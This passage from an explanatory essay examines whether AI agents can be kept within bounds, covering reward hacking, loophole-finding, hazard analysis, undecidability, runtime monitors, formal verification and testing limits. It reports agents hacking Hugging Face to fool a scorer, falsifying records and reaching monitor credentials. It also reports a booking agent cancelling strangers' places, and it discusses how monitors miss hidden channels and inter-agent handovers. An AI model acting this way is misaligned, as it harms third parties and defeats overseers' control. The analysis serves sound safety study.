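4. The developer forbids it to say anything false. It reserves a place in every class for the next three months, so that the user always has one, and lets most of them go to waste.

The fourth route breaks none of the rules and probably deprives more people of a class than the original cancellation did. It is also not very near to the first, but despite its name, the argument only requires that some bad route that serves the goal remains. The rules now also block acceptable actions. The second stops the agent from swapping places with a friend of the user who has agreed to it, and the third stops it from asking.

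Arbital sets out three preconditions for the argument to apply: the system is searching for whatever meets some criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe every relevant alternative, and the developer cannot specify exactly what people value. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second, because someone can check every square. Chess is much richer but does not meet the third, because a programmer can define winning exactly. A booking agent with access to email and the open internet meets all three.

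In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to the one this argument describes. They created 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. One language model proposed strategies, a second scored the results, and training reinforced whatever scored well. Each time the first model found a loophole, the program added a rule against it, and later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing.

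The model was not told to look for loopholes, but in the systems based on real regulations it rediscovered about 61% of those that the authorities had closed. It found 43% when the researchers did not train it and only prompted it repeatedly with the growing list of rules. New rules did not stop the model from finding loopholes, because training shifted towards subtler ones.

The set-up favoured this outcome, since a strategy was rewarded most for beating the previous best score without breaking a rule. A language model also decided which strategies matched which loopholes, although it agreed with human judgement on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. A less prominent result may matter more to whether loopholes can be listed in full. In 20 of the invented systems, Liu and colleagues had planted the loopholes themselves, and about 34% of the distinct strategies the model found matched none of them. Some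 of those strategies may not exploit genuine loopholes, but if even a fraction do, Liu and colleagues did not know about all the flaws in rules they had deliberately made flawed.

One response is to let the system work out the general principle behind the prohibitions. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, describes a cleaning robot that has broken a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and gets a new rule each time. The robot would do better to conclude that it should not break vases. One commenter objected that this works only when the intended principle is also the simplest one that fits the examples. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example too. The post's author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

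The vase problem now seems less pressing, because language models understand without being told that a rule about white vases also covers blue ones. But they can still break rules they understand, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected more generally in the comments on Arbital that a system which maximises an explicit goal subject to a list of exceptions was doomed anyway. He therefore saw the argument as a reason to build something else, not as a prediction about AI in general. Yudkowsky expected advanced systems to end up maximising something whatever their designers intended. Today's agents fit neither description neatly, because they do not maximise one written formula, but training has rewarded them for results and their developers add rules after incidents. The Arbital entry recommends replacing the list of exceptions with a list of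 approved strategies and letting the system use only those. Default deny, a rule that forbids everything not expressly permitted, is based on the same idea.

### When the objective leaves something out

Two mathematical results show why a nearly complete specification may not be good enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* features of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot keeps increasing that objective as far as it can.

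If the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could give up a little of a missing feature to gain more of one that counts. The second theorem is about how bad this is for the person. It assumes that, for any level of well-being, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any given level of well-being, the person ends up below it if at least one missing feature can fall far enough.

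The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only the first two. As the system raises those two evenly, the total climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5, so the early results would suggest that the objective is a good one. But the system keeps raising the first two scores until the four are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total falls to roughly 14.

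The theorem holds whichever features are missing and however the robot goes about its work, so people can know that a failure will happen without foreseeing which one. But it assumes that the robot optimises without limit. A booking agent that stops when it has a place in one class will not drive anything to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can benefit by revising the objective at regular intervals, if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for the person to react. OpenAI's agents did not meet the last condition in July, when their attack was over before the company knew about it.

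The second result is about proxies. A proxy is a score that stands in for what people actually want, the "true reward". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if an agent could move from one policy to another that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In symbols, with *J* for a policy's expected score, the proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

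J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is safe as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. This proxy leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

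That changes once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all policies are open to the agent, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally, which are useless. Each reward can be pictured as a direction on a map. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some step increases one and decreases the other.

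This also covers lists of prohibitions written as penalties in the score. An objective with a thousand penalties is still a proxy, and unless it reproduces the true ranking, it is hackable somewhere. But as Skalse and colleagues write, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is strict enough to count cases that would never arise, such as a robot that could solve climate change instead of washing the dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, on which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than some baseline policy. Using that definition, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with human feedback is not hackable.

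Skalse and colleagues also prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the policies available to an agent or how hard it optimises. Either limit is a way to bound an agent without listing what could go wrong.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People can know something about what an agent will do without listing everything it might do. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its next move, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would play well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of knowledge after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write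 convincingly about a character far more intelligent than himself. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer grows less confident about its actions and more confident about their outcome.

A thought experiment shows that this differs from ordinary randomness. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each option is, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing from your probabilities. You have the same expectations about either machine's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason you missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

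An agent is easier to predict when it is less capable than the observer. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes Maia, a project that trains chess engines to predict human players' moves at various skill levels. Arbital notes that uncertainty about an agent's moves can also disappear when a domain is simple enough that the observer already knows the best play.

This kind of foresight is less useful for a booking agent than it is in chess. Only the result matters in a chess game, so it is enough to predict a win. But a prediction that an agent will get its user into a Pilates class leaves out what happens to the other members. As the agent becomes more capable, it is safer to predict that the user will get a place, but there are also more ways for things to go wrong for the other members.

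Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that unpredictability is unavoidable in principle. His proof is that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

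One weak point in the argument is its assumption that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. In principle, someone could learn its next move this way without being any good at chess. But nobody could do it fast enough to be useful, and it amounts to running the program slowly rather than foreseeing what it will do. The argument therefore holds up fairly well as a claim about human insight, but it doesn't show that such prediction is impossible in principle.

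The proof also covers only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance, and that people can often predict the overall result without predicting the steps that lead to it. The proof therefore does not rule out estimating how often an agent breaks a rule.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible needs the further premise that no limit can hold across all the actions open to the system. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, but anyone could be sure that it would not cancel a gym booking, because it had no connection to a gym. The premise may be true of a superintelligence, but the proof does not establish it.

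The argument is too narrow because it concerns only systems smarter than people, and an agent can be hard to predict without being smarter than anyone. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage about an AI that explores options people find hard to consider while being less competent overall. OpenAI's agents in July were hard to predict partly because they were wrong about the scorer.

### Listing kinds instead of instances

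Companies can still list the kinds of thing that can go wrong, and they already do. Scale AI, which tests other companies' agents, begins each project by writing a "harm taxonomy", according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. The taxonomy usually has around 15 categories, some general, such as violence, and others specific to the client, such as giving bad legal advice. For each category, Scale writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output, which give testers something definite to look for.

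Researchers have also produced taxonomies of specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes four levels, from exploiting surface features, such as a grader's preference for long answers, to manipulating the tests, tools and logs that people rely on for oversight. The July attack fits the upper levels well, since the agents tried to fool a scorer and falsify records. But taxonomies differ in how finely they divide the subject. *SpecBench* (2026) mentions another dataset with 54 categories.

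Listing a category of failure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise or prevent the failures in it. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cases in that dataset. IT Brew reports that in one of Scale's recent projects, human testers got a professional services firm's agents to break their listed rules 68% of the time.

Safety engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. In an established method called failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The method suits pumps and valves better than agents. In the gym incident, as Bird and ABC describe it, no part broke down. The model pursued its goal, and the booking software processed the requests it received.

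Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like these, in which the parts work but their interaction does harm. An STPA analyst first identifies unacceptable losses and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and checks each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. Each unsafe action leads to a constraint that the system must meet.

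For the gym, one unacceptable loss is that a member loses a place they were entitled to. Another is that the user loses a place or pays for a class they can't attend. The table applies the four questions to one control action, the agent's request to cancel a booking.

| How the action could be unsafe | Booking example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts when it should not | It cancels another member's place | The software accepts a cancellation only from the member who holds the place |
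| The agent fails to act when it should | It keeps the user's place after a change of plan, and the user has to pay | The agent checks the user's plans before the deadline for cancelling |
| The agent acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It gives up the user's old place before it has secured the new one | The agent secures the new place first |
| The agent stops too soon or carries on too long | It cancels one class of a series and leaves the rest | The agent confirms that it has cancelled the whole series |

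The first row would have caught the cancellation that Bird's agent reported, because it leads to the check that the gym's software lacked. The work is also manageable, since twenty actions and four questions make 80 items to consider, compared with 10^39 sequences. The number grows when the analyst has to consider each action in several circumstances.

Starting from losses also helps with the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A member suffers the same loss whether the agent cancels their place, moves it or tricks them into giving it up. An analyst who knows the agent can send messages will ask which messages could cause that loss.

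The method can still miss things in at least two ways. First, the analyst may fail to list a loss. An analyst who thinks only of members who already hold a place would see no loss when an agent books months ahead, because nobody holds those places yet. Second, the diagram may omit an action or a connection. Before May, an analyst would have had little reason to draw OpenAI's package service as a way for agents to communicate. An agent that can write programs and find new tools can also add actions and connections while it runs, which makes the diagram incomplete.

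Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company, has access to confidential code and may not be trustworthy. The loss to avoid is the agent sending the code outside the company, and the analysis examines the factors that could let this happen. A company can then check whether any of these factors are missing from its safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

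*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that checks the model's output and the engineer on call. The hazards it found are mostly mundane, such as an unlogged call to the model or a report emailed with unresolved errors. They would be easy to overlook in a list of ways that AI might misbehave, because they concern the system around the model. The analysis produced 29 principles, and the researchers tied each one to a specific point in the code that enforces it.

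## Can it be proved in advance that an agent will stay within bounds?

A hazard analysis produces constraints, such as that the gym's software should accept a cancellation only from the member who holds the place. The next problem is making sure that a system obeys them. Nobody can test 10^39 sequences of actions, but a mathematical proof can cover any number of cases at once. For example, people know that two even numbers always add up to an even number without having tried every pair. If someone could prove in the same way that an agent never cancels a stranger's booking, the proof would hold even though nobody can predict or list everything the agent might do.

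Computer science has a well-known result that seems to rule this out.

### What no program can decide

The result builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every possible program and input.

If such a tester existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of a program and runs the tester to check whether that program would finish if given its own text. If the tester outputs yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it outputs no, the contrary program stops. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore finishes exactly when the tester's output is that it will not, so the tester is wrong about at least one program.

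Henry Gordon Rice extended this in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem is about what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text reads. Whether a program's text contains the word "cancel" is easy to check. Whether the program will ever cancel a stranger's booking is a question about behaviour, and some programs do it while others don't. For any behaviour of that sort, no checker can give the right answer for every program. (Strictly, the theorem concerns the outputs that a program gives for its inputs, but the same argument works for actions.)

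The proof shows that such a checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for any program, whether it will ever cancel a stranger's booking.
2. Take any program P and input x, and ask whether P finishes on x.
3. Write a new program that first runs P on x, with P cut off from the booking system, and then cancels a stranger's booking.
4. The new program cancels the booking if P finishes, and never gets that far if P runs forever.
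5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore settles whether P finishes. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every P and x, so the checker cannot exist.

Nobody has to run the new program, because the checker only needs its text. The proof still works if the last step is any other harmful act instead of a booking.

### From arbitrary programs to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

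Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that returns the right answer for any program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues define a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program and harms people after that program finishes. HaltHarm is the new program in step 3 with a different ending, and it leads to the same contradiction, so no such Harm function exists.

The argument so far covers arbitrary programs. To extend it to a superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that it has at least one operation available that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

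The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the paper's authors, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper's claim is weaker. The abstract of Alfonseca and colleagues' 2016 preprint called "such containment" impossible, but the published version has "total containment" instead. The published version also has a new paragraph on approximate methods, which it accepts may work with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", so the result does not rule out a control that fails once in a billion runs.

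### What the theorem leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

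One of the paper's own examples has since illustrated this. A "busy beaver" is a program for a very simple abstract computer that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state programs that people believed would run forever but could not prove would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable. But even small programs can be very hard to analyse. A six-state program discovered in 2010 runs for more than 10^36534 steps before it stops.

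The definition of "containable" is also unusually demanding. It requires a control that stops every harmful run and allows every harmless one. The theorem therefore does not rule out a control that stops every harmful run but also stops some harmless ones. For example, a checker could accept only programs whose text contains no instruction to cancel a booking. If the programming language offers no other way to cancel, this checker never accepts a harmful program. It also rejects some harmless ones, such as a program that contains a cancel instruction but never runs it.

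More flexible methods make the same trade. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys a given rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. This check is mechanical, though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. In principle, an agent could be required to submit a proof with each plan, and any plan without a valid proof would be blocked, even if it was harmless.

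The proof also assumes that a superintelligence can run any program, but this supports its conclusion less than it seems to. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, which helps little with today's agents because they routinely write and run their own. However, an agent that can run any program still needs access to the outside world to act on the results. Deep Blue could not have cancelled a gym booking whatever program it ran, because it had no connection to a gym. The harm in the proof comes from a step that needs such access. If something other than the program controls that access, preventing the harm does not require knowing whether the program will finish.

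Alfonseca and colleagues consider isolation and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They object that a fully isolated AI would be useless, and that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. People want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need information about the state of the world. This may well be right about a superintelligence, but it is an argument about usefulness and not part of the theorem. The argument is weaker for a booking agent, which needs only one gym's timetable and one person's diary.

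Agents surprise people less because of undecidability than because developers don't know everything about the world in which the agents act. The Harm function takes as input *D*, a complete description of the world, which no developer has. Neither Bird nor OpenAI knew about all the software flaws that their agents found, so they could not have given even a perfect Harm function the right input. CSER makes the related point that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody intended.

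### Stopping a program without predicting it

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, studied which rules a monitor can enforce without predicting what a program will do. Such a monitor watches the program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and many operating system protections work this way.

He proved that it can enforce only safety properties. In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some defined bad event never happens, whose violation shows at a definite moment. More exactly, the rule has to meet three conditions:

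- It must be possible to judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

The last two conditions can be combined. If a run σ breaks the rule, there is some step *i* such that every run beginning with the first *i* steps of σ also breaks it. The monitor must prevent step *i*.

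Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Suppose a booking agent can read its user's private files and email the gym, and the rule is that it may not send any message after reading a private file. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has read a private file.

| What the agent tries to do | Has it already read a private file? | What the monitor does |
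|---|---|---|
| Look up the gym's timetable | No | Allows it |
| Email the gym to ask about a class | No | Allows it |
| Open the user's medical notes | No | Allows it and records that the agent has read a private file |
| Look up the timetable again | Yes | Allows it |
| Email the gym again | Yes | Stops the agent |

The monitor checks only whether the next step would break the rule, so the halting problem never arises. The check does not depend on why the agent opened the notes, what the second email contains or what the agent would have done next.

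A proof can also show that the rule holds for runs of any length. The agent starts without having read anything private, and until it does, any message it sends is within the rule. Once it has, the monitor blocks every message, and its record that the agent has read something private never changes back. If the agent has 20 possible actions, the proof has to cover each action in each of the monitor's two states, or 40 cases. These cover all 10^39 sequences of 30 steps, and all longer ones.

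This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which implies that no checker can tell whether an arbitrary program would send a message after reading a private file. A program combined with this monitor is not arbitrary, because the monitor prevents it from sending such a message. Developers can apply the same reasoning to an agent's tool calls, which are a model's requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or cancel a booking. The proof is about the rule and the software that enforces it, so it still holds if the developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

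### What a monitor cannot enforce

The example rule blocks harmless messages. After opening the medical notes, the agent cannot even tell the gym that its user is running late. The user only wants nothing in the notes to influence what the gym learns, but Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. An email that reads "See you at six" reveals something about the notes only if the agent would have written something else had the notes been different, and nobody can tell that from a single run. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that also prevents leaks, such as the example rule or, at the extreme, a ban on all actions.

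A monitor's guarantee also depends on the monitor recognising every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A monitor that counted only emails and chat messages as sending would have let agents leave notes for one another on OpenAI's package service, even if the monitor's own logic was correct. It may also not be enough to watch each agent separately. If one agent reads a private file and passes it to a second, which emails it to the gym, neither has broken the rule by itself unless the monitor counts the handover. A monitor that starts afresh each day could likewise miss a violation if the agent keeps notes overnight.

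The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor or its record. Schneider assumes this, but the assumption may not always hold. In July, OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Finally, the monitor has to be able to prevent the bad event. Schneider gives the example of a rule against waiting more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The violation is definite, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined his account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A booking agent's monitor can block the agent's own request to cancel a class, but it can only observe a cancellation by the gym.

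Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the monitor stops the agent after it has given up its user's old place but before it has secured a new one, the user has no place. Monitors that can insert or suppress individual actions, instead of just halting the program, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, but somebody has to decide what the monitor should insert.

"Do not harm the customer" is much harder to enforce than any of these rules. No request is harmful in itself, because harm depends on what the customer wants. The monitor also can't always detect the harm. If the agent tells the customer that a six o'clock class starts at seven, the customer will miss the class, but the monitor will detect only an ordinary message.

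A rule against harm faces a more basic difficulty if harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Applying the rule then requires a comparison with something that did not happen, so it fails Schneider's first condition, as the rule about leaks does. A developer could ask another AI model to judge whether each action is likely to harm the customer. This might prevent many bad actions, but the second model can be wrong, so it would not guarantee that the agent stays within bounds. A monitor can exactly enforce only a more limited rule, such as a ban on payments above £50.

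### Proving things about consequences

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, and not just about the requests it makes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of approaches with this aim. The paper's 17 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The approaches have three parts in common:

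- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The verifier can examine the AI system itself or each of its outputs, so the approach could work even if nobody understands how the system reaches its decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people want in every context, which the previous section gave reasons to think nobody will write.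 Verifiers have eleven levels. The lower ones are kinds of testing, and only the top three provide what Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong guarantees.

For the booking agent, the world model could describe each request that the gym's software accepts and how it responds. The specification could be that no other member loses a place. The verifier would check the agent's plan against both before the agent sent anything. Unlike a simple monitor, the verifier could account for indirect effects. For example, if the model included the front desk, the verifier could reject a plan to tell the staff that another member was ill.

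But the proof would be about the model, and the model might be wrong. Suppose someone had based the model on the rules on the gym's website, under which members cannot book months ahead. The verifier would then have found nothing wrong with a plan that included such requests, because in the model the software refuses them. The real software accepted them, so the agent would have got round the limit even though the proof contained no mistakes.

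### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics think this problem is much worse outside software. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he adds, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove anything strong about an AI system in the real world. He finds it puzzling that advocates of verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

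The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proposals that depend on modelling biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People do not yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and the modelling would also require quantum chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that the agent meets the specification for *n* steps. The agent will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

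(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 97% for 30 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long tasks need a very accurate model. The formula also requires someone to know ε, and a person who trusted the gym's website would have had no reason to choose a high value.

The uncertainty about people calls for a different technique. The model can define a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. The gym's receptionist might say yes, say no or not reply, and the agent's plan has to be safe in each case. This is a sensible way to avoid predicting human behaviour, but if the set includes a receptionist who removes the wrong member by mistake, no plan that involves the receptionist will pass.

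The second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if an AI can do that, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This is not very convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it after each failure, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that would do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were mistaken about the scorer they were trying to fool, which suggests that an agent can do serious damage without an accurate model of its situation.

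Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches assume much less than others. For example, disconnecting an agent from email relies on an assumption about one piece of software, whereas proving that its emails will never harm anyone relies on assumptions about everybody who might read them.

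Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the critics' case. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. They also accept that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. Some of the applications they recommend need no elaborate model of the world, such as translating software from one programming language to another and proving that it still behaves the same way, or building a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

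Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to develop verified software. He objects to treating this as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks a plan to build verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Both sides therefore want more verified software, but they disagree about whether the same methods can ever provide guarantees about people, bodies and societies.

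### Who would write the proofs?

Even without the modelling problem, verification is laborious. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees about fairly simple properties of software take a great deal of highly specialised work, much of which they expect AI to do. Nobody would have to trust the AI that writes the proofs, because they can be checked by a separate program that people can write in a few hundred lines. The check does not show whether the specification was right. Some advocates accept that the limited use of formal methods so far is evidence of real difficulties, but think that AI systems with better mathematical skills will overcome them.

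That expectation has already changed the largest public project Dalrymple has led in this area. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this kind of guarantee. One part, Technical Area 2, was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the method needs. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for its second phase.

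ARIA stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In an interview published in November, ARIA (2025) said it would more likely than not have selected no team. It also thought a dedicated team would be much less valuable than when the programme began, because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon "by default" as general AI models improved. It cited the progress of the last four or five leading models. By August 2026, ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* listed Technical Area 2 as cancelled.

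The programme continues, and ARIA has expanded Technical Area 1, which develops the underlying tools, and plans to turn them into infrastructure that anyone can use. The second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists Nora Ammann as programme director. According to ARIA's programme page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

The cancellation shows that ARIA has become more optimistic about AI's ability to write proofs, but it is not evidence that anyone can model the world well enough for those proofs to be useful. The choice of applications fits Dickson's argument, whether or not that was ARIA's reason, because people design chips and software and can describe them far more completely than a living cell. An agent's developer can likewise describe the software that handles the agent's tool calls and prove that this software enforces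 a rule. But the gym's booking system belongs to another company, and unless that company provides a proof, the developer has to make assumptions about what happens to a request after the agent sends it.

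## What can testing show about behaviour that has not yet been seen?

A developer who cannot prove how another company's booking system will handle a request can still send the request and observe the result. Testing doesn't require a mathematical model of the world, because the agent runs in the world itself or in a copy of it. The developer runs the agent many times and counts the failures. Finding none suggests that the agent is safe, but the number of runs limits how safe anyone can claim it is.

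### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a booking agent cancels a stranger's place with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the runs do not affect one another. The probability that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* clean runs wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

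(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.1%. An agent that cancelled strangers' bookings at that rate would cancel about 1,000 in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but a clean record can't show that.

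OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Even if a model completed 54,000 independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be one in 18,000, or more than 50 failures in a million uses.

Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A flight-control system was supposed to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no practical amount of testing could show that software was that reliable. They also objected to a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and engineers assume that the versions fail independently.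 If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, they fail together once in a million only if that assumption is true, and testing it would take as many runs as the shortcut was meant to save. The same objection applies to a developer who uses one AI model to check another and multiplies the two error rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. For the booking agent, 3,000 clean runs would justify only about 50% confidence that the next 3,000 will all be clean. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, can add some confidence,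 but not enough to make up for the limits of testing.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each booking takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies could complete 3 million runs in about three weeks, so the number of runs is not the main obstacle for short tasks. The calculation also depends on assumptions that are reasonable for a flight-control program but often false for an agent.

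### Where the assumptions fail

The condition that runs be independent is the easiest to break. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 different booking requests, each repeated 100 times. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the request, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Runs can also influence one another, as they did at AISI in July when agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Failures may not be independent after release either. A rate of one failure in 1,000 could mean occasional failures spread over months, or hundreds of agents failing together in a single day, as happened at Hugging Face.

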